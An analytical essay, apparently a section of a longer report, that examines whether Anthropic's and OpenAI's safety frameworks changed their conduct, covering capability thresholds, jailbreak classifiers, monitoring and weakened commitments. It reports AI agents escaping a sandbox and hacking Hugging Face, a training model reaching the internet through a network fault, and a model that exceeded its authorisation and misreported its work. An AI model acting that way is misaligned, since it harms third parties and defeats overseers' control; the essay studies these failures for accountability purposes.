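Karnofsky defends the early commitments on the assumption that even rough ones reduce some risk while companies learn to write better ones. To test this, we can check in each case what threshold the company set in writing, what it did, and whether it acted because of the threshold. The last is the hardest to establish, because the company might have taken the same precautions without a commitment.

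### Anthropic's level 3 protections

Anthropic activated its level 3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the threshold as the ability to "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but doesn't put a number on "significantly".

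But the policy also covered doubtful cases. When Anthropic announced the decision, it explained that a model needed the stronger protections if it had reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold.

Anthropic had started preparing one model earlier, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It judged that model to be far enough below the threshold, but the model had improved on tasks that stand in for weapons work. Anthropic therefore decided to apply the protections to its next top model whether or not tests showed a need, so that it would be ready in time and could start finding faults in them. Opus 4 then did clearly better on the tasks, and some outside testers reported that it performed unlike any model they had tried. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed the protections.

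The main new safeguard was a set of separate language models, called Constitutional Classifiers, that read users' requests and the model's answers and blocked a narrow range of harmful information. Anthropic also offered rewards to outsiders who found "universal" jailbreaks, which get past the safeguards reliably, and planned to fix new ones within days or weeks. It used more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. Because a model's weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out under this limit.

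The classifiers use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate requests. American law did not require these protections. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post from the time, notes that the United States had no binding rules for the most advanced AI.

There is good evidence that the threshold was a cause. In the same launch, Anthropic released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under its older level 2 protections, because its test results had not come close to the threshold. If the company had simply become more cautious, it would probably have protected both models. The classifiers also covered only biological weapons at first, much as we would expect if staff were working to meet a particular requirement.

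Karnofsky's account from inside the company supports this. He wrote in February 2026 that Anthropic would not have become as resistant to these jailbreaks without something very much like its policy. By his account, researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of pressure from the policy, but he thought the policy's help with coordination mattered even more. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the company's products, other staff had to handle complaints and exemption requests, and partners that sold the models had to run the same safeguards. Many of these people had other priorities. The policy gave them a common goal, and a Responsible Scaling Officer followed up on it.

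Publishing the reasons for the safeguards helped too. When someone proposed changing one, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next report.

Karnofsky has a stake in the policy, but he was candid about its failures. He was unsure whether resistance to jailbreaks had been worth the effort. He thought the results on security were mixed, partly because staff disagreed about what level 3 required. The standard called for high protection against "most attackers". Some employees thought this included skilled colleagues with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available. Others assumed a lower standard, and he thought the company probably met it even without the limits on outgoing data.

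The policy led Anthropic to build up its security work and protect its weights more aggressively. But Karnofsky worried that this had drawn effort away from many small, dull improvements that would protect against a wider range of attacks.

The policy had less effect on preparations for level 4. Staff generally understood level 4 to require protection against state-backed attackers, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without pausing development, potentially for years. The urgency that had driven the work on level 3 disappeared. He concluded that a commitment motivates a company best when its target is ambitious but achievable. If he is right, these commitments may do the least to reduce the greatest dangers, because nobody yet has an achievable way to protect against them.

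### OpenAI's precautionary ratings

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its safety framework, rates a model "High" in biology if it gives novices "meaningful" help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then strengthen security and have safeguards in place before release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its own leaders, bases the rating on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, not on test scores alone.

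OpenAI used this discretion to act early. In June 2025, as its models approached the biology threshold, it described how it was strengthening safeguards and expanding tests. The next month, it rated ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, High in biology as a precaution. In December, OpenAI wrote that it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity. It first treated a model as having reached that level in February 2026.

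OpenAI's reasons for acting are harder to determine. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI credits its framework with having "guided" it through the biology transition, but a company would probably say that in any case. OpenAI may also have been following Anthropic, which had activated its own protections two months before the biology rating. OpenAI acknowledges in the framework that two of its internal reports, one on a model's capabilities and one on its safeguards, parallel Anthropic's. If OpenAI was imitating Anthropic, Anthropic's commitment, rather than OpenAI's own, still deserves part of the credit.

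OpenAI's definition of its cybersecurity threshold leaves much open to interpretation. The framework describes a High model as one that removes bottlenecks to cyberattacks, for example by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". In December 2025, OpenAI explained the same rating as the ability either to develop working attacks on "well-defended systems" through previously unknown flaws, or to "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. The first condition might be harder to meet than the original and the second easier, so an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI had raised the threshold, lowered it or only rephrased it.

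### The first "Critical" rating

OpenAI's next threshold, "Critical", had a stricter consequence, which was to "halt further development" until the company had specified safeguards and security standards for a Critical model. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

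On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this rating for Astra, then unreleased. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100 percent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on that test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

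Whether two systems count as "many" is debatable. A company that wanted to avoid the rating could have argued that they don't, but OpenAI chose the more cautious reading.

On 7 August, OpenAI began requiring monitoring whenever Astra used tools, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls. When it released the model, it planned to limit the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, then extend them to more people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. The threshold probably caused at least part of this response, because the measures closely match the danger it describes and some started on the day OpenAI announced its doubts.

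But it is unclear whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development. It stopped some work on Astra and continued the rest under new controls. On a strict reading, all further development should have stopped, because OpenAI had no published standard for Critical models on 7 August. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet confirmed the rating, or that its new controls were the standard. OpenAI had also written in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical, but on 18 August it was still planning that update.

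In the post that confirmed the rating, OpenAI also judged its own safeguards and concluded that they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". On OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still failed to refuse about 1 in 12. Other safeguards might catch those requests, but OpenAI did not state what failure rate would have been too high. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, called the standard for High safeguards "super vague" because "sufficiently minimizing" risk is the right aim at any level of danger.

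### What prompted the pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber abilities escaped from their isolated test environment, or sandbox, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says that Astra was not involved. A series of pauses followed:

| When | What OpenAI stopped | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| July, immediately after the incident | Research runs of its most advanced models that could execute code or use tools with internet access | The incident |
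| Two weeks that summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The incident, and in another account also Astra's possible Critical rating |
| From 7 August | Astra work that did not meet the new security controls | The possible Critical rating |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The need for safer and more secure training environments |
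| From 20 September, for 11 days | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A second escape, during training |
| 28 September | The planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in safety tests |

OpenAI gave two explanations for its two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, cites both the incident and the early evidence about Astra. The September post says the pause came after the incident and was meant to harden the company's training systems.

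The dates make the incident more likely to have been the main cause of the two-week pause. The August post describes the pause in the past tense. If it was over by 18 August, it must have begun by 4 August, before OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, though early test results may already have worried the staff. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports OpenAI's position that its new safety measures as a whole were not solely a response to the breach.

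The September pause had a clearer cause. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days because a model in training had used a network fault to get limited access to the internet, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on a later OpenAI statement. The report doesn't mention a new capability rating.

After the Hugging Face incident became public, Anthropic found that its own models had also broken into outside systems during evaluations. At the end of August, it reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It had dropped its pause commitment in February, so that commitment can't have caused these pauses. Companies can evidently pause without having promised to, at least for a few weeks and after an embarrassing failure.

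OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the delay to concerns among OpenAI's researchers. In The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, says the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation or for telling users what work it had done. Her explanation did not involve a new capability threshold.

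The framework may still have played a part. It requires safeguards against a model that acts against its developer's wishes. One way to meet this requirement is to show that the model reliably follows instructions, which is hard if the model exceeds its authorisation. But OpenAI described the problem as a failure to meet its own safety standards, and Jain's explanation includes no threshold for how often a model may fail before the company holds it back.

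### Did the frameworks cover internal testing?

Nobody outside OpenAI was using the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so rules for released models could not have stopped them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also covered important agents that only the company's staff used, if they greatly extended what AI could do. For models rated High in cybersecurity, it required safeguards against misaligned behaviour (actions the developer did not intend) before "large-scale internal deployment".

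It is unclear whether a test counts as deployment under that rule. The framework explicitly required safeguards during development for Critical models. For less capable models, it required security controls during development, and OpenAI could select a version for assessment before release if it expected severe risks. The Safety Advisory Group decided ambiguous cases. In May 2026, OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet new legal requirements, but that document says only that risk assessment "may" take place during development.

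OpenAI had foreseen this kind of failure, warning in its April 2025 framework that a model able to get around sandboxing or monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. Yet fifteen months later it was not monitoring all of its research runs that used tools. It had concentrated on internal deployments and on training runs for its most advanced models, which it considered the riskiest. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the incident. If so, it protected the public better from its customers' use of the models than from its own tests.

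The gap was easier to overlook because the framework sets a high threshold for severe harm, and a break-in at one company falls far below it. So OpenAI could have followed every rule about severe harm and still had the incident.

Wider coverage might not have been enough either. Risk assessments under Anthropic's February 2026 policy covered models used only inside the company, but its models still broke into outside systems.

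After the incident, OpenAI adopted much more specific rules. It required stronger isolation for any research run that executes untrusted code. It also required monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the runs it covers. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, a vice president at the company, said that researchers could not resume work until it met the requirements, however long that took.

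These are if-then rules too, and staff can tell whether they have followed them. OpenAI tested the monitoring system by replaying the records of the Hugging Face incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. That was an easy test, because OpenAI knew about the incident when it designed the system. The September escape is better evidence. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

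### How far to trust the evidence

Almost all of this evidence comes from the companies. They chose which test results to publish and explained their own decisions, sometimes giving more than one explanation. Outsiders have trouble confirming even basic facts. In August 2026, for example, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks (Engadget, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

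Independent checks have begun. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announces that METR and three other organisations will assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. These organisations may be able to establish whether the current protections work, but they can't observe what OpenAI would have done in 2025 without a framework. The closest thing to a comparison with and without a framework is Anthropic's decision to protect Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 differently. That decision shows that the threshold affected where the company used its protections, but not how much safer those protections made anyone.

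By the summer of 2026, California could fine OpenAI if it broke its own framework, so OpenAI's response to the Critical rating was no longer purely voluntary. The 2025 cases are therefore better evidence of what a commitment can do by itself.

### Caution that companies could afford

Loose thresholds let both companies act before they had proof. If Anthropic had promised to add protections only once novices had made a weapon in a trial, it could have released Opus 4 without them. But a precise threshold can also let a company act without proof. Suppose a company believes there is a 30 percent chance that its model has crossed a precisely defined line. If its rule requires protections unless that chance is below 5 percent, it must add them. Anthropic's rule for doubtful cases worked in much the same way, though without numbers, so its decision to act early owed more to that rule than to the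 vague word "significantly".

Vagueness did more harm when a company had to decide how much a rating required it to do. Anthropic's employees worked towards two different security standards, and OpenAI decided for itself that a partial pause was enough and that its safeguards for Astra were sufficient. These decisions may have been reasonable, but the written commitments give outsiders little basis for checking them.

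The cases are also limited as evidence because, after each precautionary rating, the company could keep selling its models with added safeguards or limits on access. None of the ratings required a company to give up a product for a year, which would have been a much harder test of a vague commitment.

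## Did revision make the commitments more rigorous?

Karnofsky's defence of rough commitments depends on companies improving them with use. Anthropic's revisions are the easiest to check because its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) ends with a log of every version since 2023.

| Version | More specific or stricter | Looser | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; written reports on capabilities and safeguards | No tests fixed in advance; longer gaps between tests; wider escape clause | Fixed tests and methods go out of date |
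| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | Threshold for helping state weapons programmes; AI research threshold split in two | No deadline for defining the next level's tests | Dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | None | Level 3 security no longer covers skilled insiders | Few employees could steal a model |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Regular Risk Reports; a Roadmap of safety goals | Pause commitment dropped; stronger security only recommended to the industry | Stopping alone could make the world less safe |
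| Anthropic 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold; more power to demand outside review | Fewer employees see unredacted reports | Ambiguous wording; need for secrecy |
| OpenAI's second version, April 2025 | Severe harm defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Persuasion no longer covered; safeguards need only "sufficiently minimize" risk; requirements may fall if a rival is less careful | Other policies cover persuasion |
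| Google DeepMind's second and third versions, 2025 | Recommended security level for each threshold; new threshold for manipulation | Some commitments weakened | None clear for some changes, according to the SaferAI audit |

Anthropic has added thresholds and now publishes much more about its risks, but it has also reduced what it must do when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI announced another rewrite of its commitments in August 2026. It matters whether any new version keeps the phrase "sufficiently minimize", because OpenAI itself decided that Astra's safeguards met that standard.

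### What Anthropic learned in its first year

When Anthropic published its second version, it also reviewed how well it had kept to the first. Anthropic reported four shortfalls:

- It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced some tests of a model's ability to act alone without updating the policy that named them.
- Some tests left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step.
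- The tests in one area were not designed to establish the promised sixfold safety margin.

Anthropic judged that none of these had reduced safety much. It began tracking the gaps in its testing methods. In the other three cases it changed the rule, including by extending the deadline it had missed by three days to six months.

Anthropic's reasons for this were plausible, although it looks like a company excusing itself. The short deadline had pushed staff to test often instead of testing well. Anthropic had also found that nobody could reliably predict how much more computation would make a model dangerous, so it could not honestly claim a sixfold margin. This is the kind of learning Karnofsky predicted. But aviation regulators respond to missing data by requiring extra margin, whereas Anthropic replaced its number with an informal estimate.

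One of the looser rules made the policy more cautious. The first version named test results that would trigger level 3, while the second required an affirmative case that a model was far enough below the threshold. The new rule is less specific, but it puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Campos wanted. When Anthropic could not make the case for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had to add protections. Under the old rule, a model that scored just below the trigger would not have needed them.

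### Rules that changed as models came close

On 31 March 2025, less than two months before it activated its level 3 protections, Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level before its models reached the one below. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The new promise requires a review, but Anthropic could complete one without defining the next level.

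On 14 May 2025, eight days before the activation, Anthropic narrowed the level 3 security standard. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats it covered, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders, including any who acted on their own. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to make this possible. But an employee who stole a model and posted it online would also give large numbers of people an unguarded copy, and Anthropic published no estimate of how likely that was.

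A third example comes from early 2026. Anthropic's policy had a threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write a case identifying the main risks from a model with goals of its own and explaining how the company had reduced them. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later it removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one. But it had already begun writing sabotage risk reports for its strongest models without waiting for one to cross the lower threshold.

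The timing fits two explanations. People examine a rule most closely when they are about to have to follow it, so they find its mistakes then. The rule also starts to cost money at that point, which gives them a reason to change it. Karnofsky had been pushing for the February 2026 rewrite for a year, so Opus 4.6 can't have been the original reason for it.

### What version 3.0 changed

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed that language.

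The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help novices make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep its level 3 protections or better. For models that dramatically speed up AI research, its own plans differ greatly from its recommendations for the industry. The July 2026 text recommends that developers secure such models against well-resourced attackers, which would probably require the fourth of RAND's five security levels, and against malicious insiders, including the company's chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all its critical development work, and assess its models' behaviour. It believes the recommended measures would keep the risk low, but says it can't promise to carry them out alone.

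Two promises to delay remain, and both depend on competitors. Anthropic will hold back a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe, and Anthropic's own precautions are weaker. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition applies.

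In return, readers get much more information. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Each report must assess the risk that remains after protections and explain whether the benefits justify it. The earlier policies had no regular report of this kind. Mature industries estimate residual risk in the same way, but Anthropic still has no stated risk tolerance to compare the result with. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk is worth taking. If their case depends heavily on competitors being just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must also approve.

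Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides its argument about misaligned models into eight claims, much like a safety case. A critic can therefore attack a particular step, such as the claim that the company has considered enough ways for harm to occur. The headings describe several dangers as "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" or "very unlikely". Unless each phrase stands for a range of probabilities, Campos could ask the same question about them he asked in 2023.

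The other new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but achievable. They are not binding, but some are easier to check than the old commitments. One goal named both a comparison and a date. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic was to build a method for finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished in October 2026, though Anthropic both wrote the goal and graded the result.

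### Karnofsky's three reasons

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues first that binding promises are hard to get right. A promise based on a good prediction makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later, but one based on a bad prediction can commit it to a lot of work that reduces little risk. The sixfold margin supports his argument, since Anthropic had promised something that nobody knew how to measure.

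His second reason is that thresholds distort judgement when crossing them has serious consequences for the company. He had felt pressure to find that Anthropic's models had not reached the next thresholds, because declaring one crossed could have badly damaged the company for little public benefit. He expects more candid assessments if such a declaration no longer has those consequences.

Karnofsky is right about the incentive, but removing the consequence is only one way to deal with it. An aircraft maker also has a strong financial reason to find its design safe, so the FAA keeps the limit and makes the final finding itself. Anthropic could have kept the consequence and let outsiders decide. Karnofsky would reply that suitable reviewers were hard to find and that the consequence itself was a mistake.

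His third reason is that acting alone would not help. He expects that a company that stopped without convincing evidence of danger would look alarmist, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire. According to the policy, the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace.

Anthropic and Karnofsky give different main reasons for the revision. Karnofsky writes that it was above all about learning from design flaws. Anthropic's policy describes the new approach as "driven by a collective action problem", meaning that no company can make the world safe alone. The difference matters because Karnofsky had predicted in 2024 that companies would find and fix flaws in their commitments, while critics had predicted that competition would weaken the commitments. Anthropic's explanation fits the critics' prediction at least as well as Karnofsky's.

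### GovAI's mixed verdict

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because they thought dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying it. They saw three options for the company: keep the pause commitment and pause, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly and add something else. They preferred the third, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

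Williams and Freund also saw no sign that Anthropic was weakening existing protections, and they valued reports on models that only the company's staff use. But Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. It could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required the board to approve its most capable models. Neither would have required it to stop development while rivals continued. Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

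Whether the exchange reduced risk depends partly on how likely Anthropic was to pause. Suppose the yearly risk would be 0.1 percent if the company stopped when its old policy required it to and 2 percent if it did not, and that the new reports and goals reduce the risk to 1.5 percent without a pause. If there was a 10 percent chance that Anthropic would have stopped, the expected risk under the old policy is 1.81 percent (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 2), which is worse than under the new one. If the chance was 40 percent, the expected risk under the old policy is 1.24 percent, which is better. The two policies are equal at about 26 percent. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning could lead someone who never believed Anthropic would pause to welcome a revision that alarmed people who did.

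### The charge that Anthropic broke a promise

Zvi thinks it was better for Anthropic to announce the change than to break its commitment quietly later, but he still counts the change as a broken promise. He points out that the old escape clause applied only if a less careful competitor was at or near a dangerous threshold, while the new policy allows Anthropic to be the first to cross one.

Karnofsky says that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, but accepts that the company gave too strong an impression that it would pause alone. Zvi quotes an earlier exchange in which Evan Hubinger sharply rebuked a critic who thought the conditions for a pause were unclear. Hubinger cited the policy's statement that Anthropic would pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". After Anthropic rewrote the policy, he maintained that he had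 meant only that it drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move, though the critic would have had little reason to read his reply that way.

Oliver Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and agreed that Anthropic should abandon it, but he still wanted people to hold the company accountable. Breaking a mistaken promise can be the right choice, but if a company faces no consequences for doing so, people have less reason to trust its next promise. Ruben Bloom, another critic Zvi quotes, had seen this happen before. In 2022, Anthropic employees reassured him that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. After it did, people pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy as the reason to trust it.

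Sam Bowman of Anthropic said the company had misjudged what the political environment would be by 2026, and that its new commitments still had some force. This is a fair explanation of the change. But people had relied on the old promise when deciding whether to work for Anthropic or support it, and they could not undo those decisions.

### A threshold crossed in November 2026

Anthropic's next clarifications soon tested Karnofsky's point about incentives. The AI research threshold that the company kept in version 3.0 was already defined numerically, as compressing two years of AI progress into one. In April, Anthropic clarified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July, it added that a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if AI was making progress much faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic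 reasoned that steady progress does not necessarily lead to runaway acceleration.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with the August report that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and a great deal of other confidential data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

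The estimate of 1.9 therefore did not settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. It is below 2, but the interval includes 2, and under the policy the answer also depends on how much of the speed-up is due to AI. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought that Anthropic had already crossed it.

Five days after METR's review, Anthropic agreed that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the announcement from the company's prospectus, the document it must file before selling shares to the public. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about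 this.

This is some support for Karnofsky's view. Anthropic declared early, and on uncertain evidence, that it had crossed an important threshold. Under the old policy, a similar declaration could have required a pause. But outsiders had just argued publicly that Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold, and a company can face legal trouble for misleading investors. Anthropic may have been more candid because of the new policy, or because of pressure from METR and securities law.

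The declaration also required less of the company. Anthropic must now get an outside review of any Risk Report that covers such a model and has significant redactions. It must delay only if one of the two conditions about competitors holds. The first probably doesn't hold, since Amodei has said that leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

Anthropic slowed down anyway. On 30 November, Amodei announced in an essay that the company had raised the standards it must meet before training its next generation of models. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports a delay of at least six weeks and the transfer of more than 100 additional employees to safety work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the essay as announcing a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said no incident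 had prompted the delay.

Those who trusted Anthropic's judgement can point out that it delayed even though it had not promised to. Critics can reply that it also chose how long the delay lasted. A pause under the old policy would have lasted until the required protections were ready, and Karnofsky thought that could take years.

### Weakening across the industry

Other companies besides Anthropic also loosened their commitments. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigned in 2023 for a pause in AI development, published a new edition of its AI Safety Index. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that no company received a grade above C+. The evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier commitments.

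The institute advocates stricter control of AI, so its grades partly reflect its own standard. But Stelling and colleagues had reported weaker commitments at Google DeepMind and xAI a year earlier, and Anthropic's log records several at Anthropic. All these sources support the critics' prediction of erosion. They do not show that the companies' models became more dangerous than they would have been under the old wording, because a company may loosen a rule that did little good.

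Companies can also weaken a commitment by writing a second document. Anthropic now has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. In Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticises the framework as weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with no binding provisions on models used inside the company. If he is right, readers who follow only the better-known policy will misjudge what the law can hold Anthropic to.

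### How to tell improvement from weakening

Outsiders can't judge a revision without a complete log of what changed. Anthropic's change log covers small revisions well. Its website offers marked-up copies of versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 that show every altered line. It lists none for versions 2.0 and 3.0, which changed the most. The log describes version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to a separate post.

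The company also has to explain each change, and the kind of reason matters. When the NIH relaxed its rules on genetic experiments, it could point to years of work in which the feared harms had not appeared, a record that critics could check. If a company loosens a rule because competitors would not follow it, the reason may be sound, but it is not evidence that the danger is smaller.

A company can give a good reason for weakening a rule without showing how much more risk it is now willing to accept. To show that, it has to compare the risk permitted by the old and new rules, using the same assumptions for both. It should base the comparison on the most dangerous model that each rule would allow, because a weaker rule may make no difference until next year's models and then make a large one.

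The removal of insiders from the threats covered by level 3 security shows how this could work. The company in the earlier example accepts a 1 percent yearly risk of a major cyberattack with a stolen model, and a theft has a 20 percent chance (0.5 × 0.4) of leading to one. Suppose outsiders have a 4 percent chance of stealing the model in a year, and insiders have a 0.2 percent chance under the old standard and 2 percent under the new one. The risk of an attack would rise from 0.84 percent (4.2 × 0.2) to 1.2 percent (6 × 0.2), which is above the company's limit. If the insiders' chance rose only to 0.5 percent, the risk would be 0.9 percent and the change would be acceptable. Experts would have to guess these figures, but critics could see each guess and challenge the ones they doubted.

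Anthropic's own revisions do well on reasons and badly on comparisons:

| Change | Reason given | Comparison of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders excluded from level 3 security | Jailbreaks are a likelier route to mass misuse than theft | In words only: no significant effect |
| Pause commitment dropped | Less careful developers would set the pace | An argument about the whole industry, without figures |
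| Nuclear and radiological weapons removed from the risks covered | None, according to Williams and Freund | None |
| AI research threshold clarified in July 2026 | Steady progress need not lead to acceleration | None |

By this test, the new reports and outside reviews are improvements, because they give readers new information without permitting extra risk. Dropping the pause commitment weakened the written rule. The old policy limited risk to "acceptable levels", which was vague and subject to an escape clause, but the new one allows any level of risk that the company's leaders believe the benefits justify. The November delay suggests they may use that freedom well, though the rule no longer requires them to.

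Another revision may follow. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic is considering changes to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models. The company does not currently expect that Claude could safely design and build its successors without "meaningful" human oversight. To turn that expectation into a commitment outsiders could check, it would have to specify which decisions people must make themselves, and what happens if they can no longer follow the work well enough to make them.
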